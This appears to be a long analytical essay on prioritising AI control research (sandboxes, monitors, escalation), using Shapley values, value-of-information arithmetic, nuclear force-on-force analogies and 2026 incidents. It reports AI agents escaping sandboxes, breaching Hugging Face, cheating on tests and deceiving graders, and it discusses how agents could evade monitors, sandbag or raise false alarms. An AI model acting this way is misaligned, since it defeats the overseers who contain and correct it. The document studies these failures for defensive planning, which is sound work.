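Treat the first company's protocol as three layers: a sandbox, a monitor and escalation, which includes both recognition and response. Together they prevent 0.64 of harm per attempt. The sandbox adds 0.50 in four of the six orders and only 0.36 in the two where it comes last, so its Shapley value is

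(4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.36)/6 ≈ 0.45

The monitor adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before escalation. In the other three it adds 0.28 once and 0.14 twice, so its average over all six is about 0.09. Escalation has the same average. The averages for the three layers add up to 0.64, which is useful for dividing a bonus or a budget among the teams that built the layers.

Shapley proved in 1953 that his method of dividing credit is the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. For example, a layer that adds nothing to any combination must get no credit. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether axioms designed for games suit the ranking of variables in statistical models, and asks why a variable's importance should depend on its performance in every smaller model. These objections largely apply to protections as well. A company that will never run the agent without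 a sandbox might ask why it should care how a monitor performs without one. To use Shapley's method, testers would still have to pay a red team to attack that version.

The greater problem with using Shapley values to choose research is that they measure what a layer contributes now, not how much improving it would help. If the sandbox in the example were perfect, its Shapley value would rise to 0.91, but further research on it would be worth nothing. The monitor and escalation have equal Shapley values, but improving response by ten points removes 60% more harm than improving monitoring by ten points.

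Shapley values can also reward duplication. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that they may give weight to irrelevant variables, which undermines their use for deciding which variables to keep. In the earlier example of two very similar monitors, with the sandbox in place, whichever monitor is added first prevents 24.5 successes per 100 attempts and the other prevents 0.5, so each has a Shapley value of 12.5. That value may be a fair way to credit two teams, but a company deciding whether to keep paying for the second monitor should use the 0.5 successes it prevents when the first is already running.

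### When to improve the evaluation instead

The two companies in the first table need different research. A manager who doesn't know which one her own company resembles could pay for a better evaluation before choosing. The value of information is how much her decision would improve, on average, if she learned the answer first.

*Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966) describes a company bidding for a contract. The company knows only that its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its cost before bidding would add 1/96 to its expected profit, while learning the rivals' bid would add 27/96. Knowing the rivals' bid is worth 27 times as much, though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can use that knowledge to control whether it wins the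 contract.

No study of a question can be worth more than perfect information about it, which is rarely available. A manager can therefore use the value of perfect information to reject some evaluations before anyone designs them.

Suppose a company runs several similar agents. Each has its own sandbox and monitor, but they share the same auditors and response staff. The company can afford one project per agent, which adds ten points to either containment or monitoring. Both options cost the same. The manager thinks hq is equally likely to be 0.35 or 1.

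| | Harm removed if hq = 0.35 | Harm removed if hq = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment project | 0.072 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Monitoring project | 0.0175 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Better project in each case | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

Without more information, she should choose containment and expect to remove 0.046 per agent. If she knew hq, she could remove 0.061, so the information is worth 0.015 per agent.

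Whether she should buy the evaluation depends on how many projects it would guide. Suppose that measuring hq costs as much as one project. With a single agent, the evaluation would use up the whole budget and prevent no harm. With ten agents, she could fund ten containment projects and reduce harm by a total of 0.46. If she instead paid for the evaluation and nine well-chosen projects, the reduction would be about 0.55. The evaluation breaks even at about four agents.

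A less reliable evaluation is less useful. If drills with planted cases identify the right value of hq only 80% of the time, the average falls from 0.061 to about 0.053. With ten agents, the evaluation and nine projects then remove 0.47, barely more than the 0.46 that ten projects remove without the evaluation.

Measuring hq is also worth less if the manager is already fairly sure of its value. If she is 90% sure that hq is 0.35, even a perfect measurement adds only 0.003 per agent, and she would need at least 24 agents to justify it. If containment costs eight times as much per point as monitoring, monitoring is the better choice at both values of hq, so measuring hq is worth nothing for this decision, however uncertain she is.

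The value of one measurement can also depend on whether another is made. Suppose that h is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1, that q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and that the two are independent. Learning h alone is worth nothing, because containment remains the better choice on average whatever she finds. Learning q alone is worth about 0.005 per agent, and learning both is worth 0.0075. Similarly, knowing both quantities is worth 29/96 to Howard's bidder, slightly more than the sum of what each is worth alone. A study of auditors might therefore look pointless until the company has also timed its responses.

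This refines Rausand's practical advice to start with rough estimates, calculate each component's importance, and then spend most of the effort on better data for the most important ones. That is a sensible first pass, but a steep slope alone doesn't justify a measurement. In the first company, containment has by far the steepest slope, but a more precise estimate of c would be useless if no plausible value changed the choice of project.

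All these figures treat a small chance of a large harm as equivalent to a larger chance of a smaller one if the expected harm is the same. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this risk-neutral case from those in which the decision maker's attitude to risk matters. One alternative is the buying price, the most the decision maker should pay to learn the answer. If one successful attempt could bankrupt a company, the company should use a measure of this kind.

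### Research that others can reuse

The calculations so far count harm at one company. Some research helps only that company, such as closing a forgotten route out of its sandbox or adjusting a monitor to its engineers' habits. Other research produces something that many companies can use, such as better isolation software or a published method for training auditors.

Suppose an engineer-year spent on a company's own monitor adds ten points, which removes 0.0175 of harm per attempt. The same year could instead produce a general method that adds only two points to any company's monitor, which removes 0.0035 per attempt at each company. If twenty companies with the same protections and number of attempts adopt the method, it removes 0.07 in total, four times as much as the work on one company's monitor. A company that counts only its own losses will still choose to improve its own monitor,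 so a government or a charity may have to pay for the general method.

Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't cover this choice. They say they did not model a single investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks. The risks would be correlated here because twenty companies that adopt the same isolation software would share its flaws.

The value of a general method also varies between the companies that adopt it. Two extra points of monitoring remove 0.0035 at a company like the first one, but 0.010 at a company with perfect audits and responses. A funder who wants to rank research for the whole industry therefore needs evaluation results from a range of companies. Results from a single leading developer with unusually good auditors could make monitoring research look more valuable than it would be for most companies.

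The funder should also consider what would happen without the money. If another laboratory would publish the same method a year later, the grant makes the method available only one year earlier. A less impressive project that nobody else will fund could prevent more harm.

Evaluations can also be reused. Suppose ten companies each have one agent, one project to choose and the same uncertainty about hq. None would give up its only project to make a measurement. But if one study could settle the question for all ten, they could share the resources it needs and remove about 0.55 in total instead of 0.46, as the single company with ten agents did. This works only if auditors and response teams perform similarly across the companies, which the study would have to check.

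## Which assumptions fail, and does the ranking survive?

A ranking of research can be no more reliable than the evaluation it is based on, and every evaluation requires assumptions about the agent, its work, the staff and the future. Errors that exaggerate every layer's value in the same proportion don't change the ranking, but an error that exaggerates only one layer's value can misdirect a year of research.

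### The red team's powers

Testers decide what the red team knows, which tools it gets and how many agents it controls, and they assume these powers match those of the real threat.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made a similar assumption for decades. It sets a design basis threat, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. The threat specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The NRC tests plants in force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, these exercises began in 1991, and each site now has one every three years.

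The mock attackers can use only the numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so plants spend their money on defending against those. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited four sites after the NRC raised the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb in 2003. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes a second ring of vehicle barriers farther from the reactors, more guards on duty and new bullet-resistant posts. The industry's trade association put the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion. The design basis threat left out attacks from the air, and plants only had to take readily available measures to limit the consequences of such attacks.

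Cost may have influenced which weapons the attackers were assumed to have. The trade association objected that one proposed weapon would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete, and that another would cost each site $1–7 million to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. NRC staff dropped several weapons after hearing from the industry. The commissioners then removed two more, including one that the staff considered common in terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. NRC officials told GAO that the staff made their changes because of further analysis, not the industry's objections. Whatever the reason, leaving out a weapon makes the protections it would defeat look better than they are and gives plants no reason to buy stronger ones.

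The exercises also affect how plants divide spending between layers of defence. They end when the guards stop the attack, so if a plant stops every attack early, its inner defences are never tested. Industry officials suggested letting the attackers continue so that they challenge each layer in turn. Testers of AI agents can easily do this by letting an attempt continue after the sandbox blocks it and recording what the monitor and the staff would have done.

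There is a good case for a fixed adversary, though, because it makes two plants comparable. Before September 2001, the mock attackers often included guards from the plant itself, guards from other plants and state police, and the NRC found the results inconsistent. The NRC also says it bases the threat on realistic assessments of terrorist tactics and keeps it under constant review. In 2007 it widened the threat to include several teams attacking from several directions.

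The layer a control evaluation favours depends on which abilities the testers deny the red team. Limiting the red team to one agent working on one task probably favours monitoring, because the monitor sees the whole attempt. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. If agents like these could divide an attempt among themselves, a monitor that reads each trajectory separately might find nothing worth flagging, but none of them could use a network connection that the sandbox had closed.

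### The tasks and the harms

Testers also assume that their tasks and harms represent the agent's real work. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure.

Language model benchmarks often do badly by this standard. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from readily available data. Only 53% came with evidence that they were valid measures. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, nearly half measured something with a contested definition, such as harmlessness.

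These were academic benchmarks, mostly of what models can do, so the percentages don't carry over to control evaluations, but people who design control evaluations face the same temptation to use convenient tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

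A control evaluation's tasks need answers that a program can check, and such tasks tend to be self-contained. An agent can often fix a bug in a small program without the internet, the company's messages or a live database. A sandbox will therefore seem to prevent less useful work than it would in practice. Testing only harms that are easy to detect also makes the sandbox look better. Testers can easily detect a customer record leaving the network, and a sandbox can prevent this kind of harm. Subtly bad advice in a research report is much harder to score, and no sandbox would stop it.

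A company can do better than a public benchmark by drawing tasks at random from its own agent's recent work. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling (which draws a set share from each type of task) and note that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one. The company should also keep its claims narrow. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring that skill, but they want more clarity from people who use it to measure general reasoning. Results for a billing agent could likewise be valid for billing work but be weak evidence about agents that do research.

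### Behaviour under test

Pistillo and colleagues say that models are increasingly able to recognise tests and change their behaviour. They add that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models trained to be misaligned.

A control evaluation largely avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on good behaviour as evidence. The problem returns if the red team uses a model to make its attempts, since a model that holds back will make the protections look stronger than they are. Human testers can check for this by taking over some of the attempts and seeing whether they do much better.

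People also behave differently in tests. The NRC told plants the date of an exercise 8 to 12 weeks ahead. The exercises that GAO observed all followed the same schedule of day and night attacks, and the attackers usually started soon after the agreed window opened. Before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets to expect. Some notice is unavoidable because the plant needs a second set of guards to protect it during the exercise, and nobody should mistake a mock attacker for a real one.

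An AI company that runs a drill will have similar reasons to warn somebody. A warning favours escalation in the comparison, because an engineer who expects a drill will answer the page faster, whereas a sandbox works no better when it is being tested.

### Usefulness with a cooperative agent

Testers measure safety with a hostile agent and usefulness with a cooperative one. A company that combines the two scores assumes that a hostile agent would be as useful as the cooperative one.

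A hostile agent might do poor work on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with authority over research could approve safety experiments that waste resources. A hostile agent might also make some protections more burdensome. Closing the network connection blocks the tasks that need it, and the agent can't do much to change that. But the burden of monitoring depends on false alarms, and an agent can cause more of those by doing harmless things that look suspicious. In the earlier example of 50 reviews a week, twice as many false alarms would cut the share of flags that staff read from about 5% to 2.5%, and more good work would wait for review.

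The assumption is reasonable for most of an agent's time, because an agent that wants to keep its access has good reason to do its ordinary work well. If it does that work badly, this is a more serious problem for the company than an inaccurate usefulness score. When the assumption fails, however, the error favours monitoring and escalation.

### Protections that don't run

Testers normally switch on every protection and have staff follow the rules. Nuclear plants had security plans approved by the NRC, but inspectors still found lapses. Of the inspection reports GAO reviewed, 12 of 18 on routine inspections and 4 of 9 on force-on-force inspections identified problems or items that needed correction, including failures in one site's intrusion detection system. At another site, GAO's experts found a guard post where sun curtains blocked the view and video equipment blocked several gun ports.

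AI companies have lapses too, such as the automatic shutdown that failed in OpenAI's September 2026 incident. A lapse can matter more than any research project. The earlier model of harm per attempt used invented figures for a company's protections (50% containment, 80% monitoring, 70% recognition and 50% timely response), which let 36 of 100 attempts succeed. If that company's monitor covers only half of the agent's work, 43 succeed. Extending the monitor to the other half would prevent seven successes per 100 attempts, four times as many as the first engineer-year of monitoring research, and might require no research.

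Anyone who ranks research needs to know both how well a protocol is designed and whether a company follows it. Testers could reasonably reply that an evaluation measures the design and that checking compliance is a separate job. The NRC separates the two, using routine inspections to check compliance and exercises to test whether the plan works. An evaluation alone probably favours escalation most, because escalation depends on somebody doing the right thing every time, including at night, while a sandbox mostly needs attention when someone changes it.

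### Agents that don't exist yet

Research takes time, so the safeguards it produces will mostly be used on agents that nobody has tested yet. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, capabilities would double six times between the evaluation that justified a two-year project and the end of that project.

The work that agents do also changes. Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Pistillo and colleagues expect oversight to weaken as agents take on more abstract work, because staff may no longer know which goals an agent is pursuing, or why, once agents set research priorities. A ranking based on how well engineers review bug fixes may not apply to that work.

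Every score could change while the ranking stays the same. Monitors should improve along with the agents they watch, because both run on language models. Sandboxes are harder to predict, because stronger agents find more flaws in them but can also help developers find and fix them first. Escalation relies on people, who won't speed up in the same way, so today's results probably make it look better than it will be.

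Testers can look for a trend by running the same protocols against the last few generations of models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that escalation prevented 20 successes per 100 attempts by the oldest model, 15 by the next and 10 by the newest. Planners should then expect fewer than 10 by the time the research is finished.

### Why a cautious verdict isn't a ranking

Supporters of control evaluations answer many of these doubts by pointing out that testers can give the red team more knowledge, time and access than a real agent would have. Protections that hold against that red team should also hold against a weaker adversary.

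This is a good argument when the question is whether a protocol is safe enough, because overestimating the harm doesn't undermine a safety case. The NRC uses its exercises in much the same way. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes their purpose as identifying deficiencies against a threat consistent with the design basis threat.

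Cautious assumptions can support a verdict of "safe enough" but not a ranking, because the testers may have been much more cautious about one layer than another. In an invented example, the testers give the red team a complete map of the sandbox. Of 100 attempts, 20 succeed by getting out of the sandbox and 10 succeed through sabotage that the monitor misses, so the sandbox looks like the weaker layer. A real agent wouldn't have the map, and only 4 of its attempts would get out, which makes the monitor the weaker layer. The "safe enough" verdict still holds, because a company that can tolerate 30 successes can tolerate 14.

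Suppose the company can do only one project, either improving the sandbox, which would halve the escapes, or improving the monitor, which would halve the missed sabotage. In the test, improving the sandbox prevents 10 successes and improving the monitor prevents 5. Against the real agent, improving the sandbox prevents only 2, while improving the monitor still prevents 5. The ranking would have stayed the same if the testers had exaggerated both kinds of success by the same factor, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

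A strong red team also can't make up for optimistic assumptions elsewhere in the test. If the protections in this example were off for a third of the agent's work, and every attempt in that third succeeded, about 43 of 100 real attempts would succeed. The test's figure of 30 would then be too low even for judging safety.

### When the score becomes the target

Once a company or funder uses a score to choose research, researchers have a reason to raise the score itself. Bean and colleagues describe how techniques gradually become tailored to a popular benchmark even when everyone acts in good faith, because people keep the techniques that do well on it and drop the others. Models have also done significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals, probably because the originals were in their training data.

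At one nuclear site, GAO saw guards who seemed to have adapted to the exercise. In two of the mock attacks, they left outside posts covering a breach in the perimeter once they had accounted for the number of attackers specified in the regulation's design basis threat. This tactic would be reasonable only if real attackers never exceeded that number.

Working towards a test can be useful. The NRC couldn't confirm that this site's defence worked, so it ordered a second inspection. The owner said it spent $37 million on security in the six months between the two inspections. It raised guard posts for a better view, demolished buildings that could hide attackers, and added cameras and guards inside. Most of these changes would help against a larger force too.

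Monitors are probably the easiest layer to overfit to a test, because developers can try hundreds of versions on the same recorded attempts. Suppose a year of work raises a monitor's score from 80% to 92% on the attempts its developers used, but only from 80% to 84% on new attempts. The real gain is 4 points rather than 12. A sandbox project that gained 6 points on new attempts would be the better investment if a point is worth the same on both layers and the projects cost the same.

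Bean and colleagues recommend keeping a held-out set of tasks for this reason. Control evaluators should also keep a held-out set of harmful attempts and replace it regularly, because developers learn something about the set from each result.

However, unseen tasks don't expose a wrong assumption that every task shares. The guards wouldn't have learned why leaving their posts was a mistake from new exercises with the usual number of attackers, but they might have from an exercise with one extra attacker. When GAO reported, the NRC had recently approved a voluntary option of this kind. Plants that clearly defeated the first two mock attacks could choose to face one that went beyond the design basis threat. Control evaluators could similarly give the red team an additional tool or a second agent, without telling the developers in advance which.

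Who designs the test also matters. The NRC has required a clear separation between the mock attackers and the plant's guards. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant operators will take over leading the exercises by 2028, while the NRC observes. The NRC (2026) has also proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules with a performance-based framework. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that this would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protections. If regulators rely more on performance, the choice of attackers matters more. For the same reason, a blue team shouldn't choose the attempts that will decide its own budget.

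### Which rankings persist

Nobody can remove all these assumptions, but testers can find out which ones the ranking depends on. For each assumption, they choose a plausible alternative, work out the ranking again and report which parts match the ranking from the original evaluation.

The next table does this for the company in the earlier model, using invented alternatives and the same invented costs as before. Each figure is the number of successes per 10,000 attempts that one engineer-year of research would prevent.

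| What changes | Containment | Response | Recognition | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 70 | 100 | 175 |
| A real agent knows less about the monitor than the red team did, so the monitor flags 95% | 83 | 83 | 119 | 88 at most |
| Real tasks need more access, so containment defeats only 30% | 90 | 98 | 140 | 245 |
| The agent hides harm better in use than in the test, so the monitor flags 60% | 99 | 53 | 75 | 175 |
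| An uncooperative agent causes more false alarms, so auditors catch 35% of the harm flagged | 108 | 35 | 100 | 88 |
| The monitor covers only half of the work | 108 | 35 | 50 | 88 |
| Future agents are faster, so only 20% of responses come in time | 111 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

Monitoring stays first under only two of the six changes. Recognition comes first under one, and containment under the other three. Response never comes first, so the company can set that project aside unless it has reason to doubt these ranges or costs.

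Monitoring may still be the best choice if the company has to choose now. Where it doesn't rank first, it trails the leader by about 40 at most, or by about 75 if a year's work closes only half of the small gap that remains in the second row. Containment trails by 155 when real tasks need more access.

Testers should also change assumptions together, because two small errors can reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. If auditors catch only 50% of flagged harm because real harms are subtler than those in the test, monitoring leads containment by 125 to 100. If instead 35% of responses come in time because agents have become somewhat faster, monitoring leads by about 123 to 101. If both happen, containment leads by 108 to 88.

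Some of these changes need only arithmetic. Once the company has timed its responses, anyone can recalculate the ranking for a faster agent. A change in the red team's knowledge or tools needs new attempts, because nobody knows how the monitor's 80% will change until the red team has tried. If the budget allows only a few new attempts, testers should use them to test the assumptions whose failure could plausibly reverse the ranking.

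For those assumptions, the most useful figure to report is the value at which the ranking changes. In this example, with everything else as in the first row, monitoring leads if at least 30% of responses come in time. Drills that put the true share between 45% and 55% are therefore precise enough, because monitoring leads throughout that range. But if the company knows only that the share is between 20% and 60%, it should time more responses before it commits the year's research.

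## What do incidents, company practice and experts say about priorities?

To decide where research effort should go, a company can use control evaluations, but it can also study real incidents, look at what developers require of themselves and what they pay for, and listen to experts. Incidents don't depend on some of the assumptions that weaken a test, because the staff have had no warning and nobody has limited what the agents may try.

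### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data there. The agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

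OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates on which someone could have stepped in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent contacting other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; on-call staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alarm leads staff to take a compromised system offline |
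| 7 July | The cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A third alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack |

The evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone", since the company had tested the sandbox beforehand and the agents still got through it by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. But this doesn't mean that monitors deserve more research than sandboxes. The technical report recommends several independent protections for each security objective and warns that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", which is an equally strong reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

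### Missing coverage and missing knowledge

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. It ran them on many frontier training runs and most employee coding sessions, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

A security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, but nobody was monitoring the agents' behaviour in the environment the way OpenAI did elsewhere. Keirstead, a security expert quoted by the technology news site The Stack, was right that this monitoring was missing, but he went too far in concluding that the environment apparently had no monitoring beyond a recording of the model's output.

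OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Taken at face value, this means OpenAI had the right kind of monitoring tool but wasn't running it where it was needed.

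The replay is probably too favourable, though. OpenAI says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour in old records. If the replayed monitor included those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had helped shape it. A fairer test would replay the incident through the monitor as it stood the day before the escape. Even then, an early alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alarm, correctly traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue.

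A company can sort the failures in an incident by asking whether tools and rules that already existed would have prevented each one.

| What went wrong | Would existing tools or rules have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Behaviour monitors weren't running on the evaluations | Probably, if OpenAI had accepted the computing cost |
| Leaders responsible for the response didn't learn what the agents' messages meant | Probably, with clearer rules about whom to tell |
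| Staff let the run continue after the June alarm | Partly: a rule to pause by default would help, but staff also have to recognise an unfamiliar kind of danger |
| Agents exploited unknown flaws in the sandbox | Partly: stricter isolation was possible, but finding unknown flaws takes research |

On the last row, Keirstead says that testers in high-security work normally put such environments behind a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. OpenAI could have used one without any research, although it would have had to supply software to the agents another way.

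A funder who skips this sorting might read the incident as a monitoring failure and pay for a more accurate monitor, which wouldn't help while the monitor is off.

But research can sometimes fix missing coverage too. A company that can spare 10% of its computing for monitoring can monitor half its work at the 20% overhead that OpenAI estimated in August. If researchers halve the overhead, the company can monitor all its work and catch twice as many attempts at the same hit rate, assuming that attempts are spread evenly. A control evaluation that covered only the monitored half would give the lower-overhead monitor the same safety score as the original.

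Better knowledge of which work is dangerous would also help. OpenAI left its evaluations unmonitored because of how it had ranked its workloads by risk, and the ranking was wrong.

### Incidents that nobody detects

An incident log contains only the incidents somebody noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents break into outside systems 20 times and quietly sabotage research 20 times. If the company detects 90% of the break-ins and 10% of the sabotage, its log will contain 18 break-ins and two cases of sabotage. A manager who set priorities by the log would treat break-ins as nine times as common as sabotage, when the two are equally common.

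In the July incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was looking for intruders. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. If the agents had only corrupted the results of OpenAI's experiments, no other company would have had a reason to report a problem.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour when it announced a new system for such disclosures. A rising count could mean that agents are behaving worse, monitors are getting better, or the company has become more open.

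Selection bias distorts the picture of sandboxes and the picture of sabotage in opposite ways. Every escape is a sandbox failure, but an attempt stopped by a closed connection will rarely be logged as an incident. A sandbox that defeats 990 out of 1,000 attempts may therefore appear in incident logs only as ten failures. Incidents can prove that a sandbox is fallible, but we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

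A control evaluation gives a rate because the testers know how many attempts they made. Ordinary evaluations sometimes do too. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, cites a cyber evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute's agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

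The institute's staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. OpenAI's staff let their run continue after the June alarm. The two groups may have seen quite different evidence, so this one comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that stopping a run quickly depends on staff deciding to stop it at least as much as on the technology.

The agents in incidents so far also hid very little. OpenAI's technical report says that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders, and that there was little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. A monitor that reads reasoning can easily catch such agents. A red team would try to keep anything incriminating out of the reasoning, so a quick alert in a replay of these incidents is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against the adversary that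 control evaluations assume.

### What OpenAI's safety-case guidelines require

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models that call for developers to write a safety case before each training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should have a veto. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect both.

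Under the guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and outer network defences, using versions of the model taken from the training run. They should do the same to every service the model could access, such as a stored copy of the web. They should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, meaning it misses few harmful actions. The monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before harm occurs. The software that grades a model's work shouldn't have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes there could learn to leave it out. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking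 the run on that basis.

The guidelines are good evidence of what one experienced developer thinks is necessary, but they don't rank the layers. They set minimum requirements for each layer rather than a rate for trading one against another. A monitor with high recall can still raise many false alarms, and the number of false alarms determines whether automatic pauses are practical.

Some of the rules fit the failures in July better than others. According to IT之家, an affected run should pause automatically if nobody confirms a high-priority alert in time. That wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to the alarm and chose to continue. Because the alarm was real, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for ruling out a false alarm would have been more useful, provided the company had classed the alarm as severe.

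Outsiders can't yet tell how fully OpenAI follows the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough but expects that fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was.

### Does spending show value or urgency?

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Economists often infer how much people value something from what they give up for it, and by that reasoning OpenAI valued its new protections more than the two weeks of training it gave up.

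But that is the value of all the layers together, and to rank research priorities we need to know how much additional work on each layer would add. High spending on sandboxing might only mean that sandboxes are expensive to rebuild. The company may also have had reasons other than safety for spending the money. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* notes that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI.

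Timing is another problem. OpenAI wrote in August that the incident, early evidence of Astra's cyber capabilities, and rapid internal progress had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards. Urgency depends on how much would be lost by waiting, which can be a lot even for a project with little total value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a known route out of a sandbox prevents 3 units of harm a month for four months, after which a planned rebuild will make the repair unnecessary. A study of why auditors miss harm prevents nothing for six months and then 2 units a month for two years. In total, the study prevents 48 units and the repair 12. If the same engineers have to do both, they should start with the repair, because delaying it by a month would allow 3 more units of harm, while delaying the study by a month would allow 2. Anyone who inferred the company's priorities from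 its first month's budget would wrongly conclude that it considered the repair more valuable than the study.

The measures a company maintains after the pressure has eased are better evidence of its priorities. OpenAI's decision in October to train its most advanced models without live internet access is not a clear example, because it came only weeks after another escape. Anthropic had started to restrict its newer models' access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), but it had also had incidents of its own.

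A company may also adopt stricter containment because it has become less burdensome, even if the company values it no more than before. According to InfoCom, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether cutting AI data centres off from the internet was worth the burden for a company acting alone. He thought it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres. OpenAI's stored copy of the web was a less drastic option, and the company may have adopted stricter containment partly because it had found this easier way to do it.

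### Detection first or containment first

Verma (2026) makes the case for detection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written in December for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, because people can't contain or control what they can't see. Verma argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's escapes, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

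In September, a configuration error let an agent out of OpenAI's strengthened containment. If a monitor had not flagged the incident, the company might have gone on believing that the containment was working. Detection therefore helps engineers find which part of the sandbox to repair next, a benefit that a safety score leaves out.

Taken literally, though, Verma's claim about what people can't see is too strong, since a closed network connection also stops uploads that nobody notices. But people need detection to find out that the connection is no longer closed.

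The best argument for putting containment first is that it doesn't depend on human attention. A sandbox also acts as fast as the agent, and it can limit the damage from an attack that no monitor developer has anticipated. It would have made the decision on 27 June much less important.

The SC Media column argues for limits that an agent can't change, such as credentials that cover only its current task and permission checks before each action. It distinguishes policies an agent is expected to follow from controls that prevent it from acting. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's model found an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's models got out through a misconfigured test environment, but in both cases the damage depended on what the models could reach.

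Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argued in August 2025, before these incidents, that people should keep the higher-level decisions and give agents routine work. Its author had tried approving a coding agent's commands one at a time, but he often didn't understand the requests and soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. His experience is a reason to prefer limits that don't depend on a tired person's judgement.

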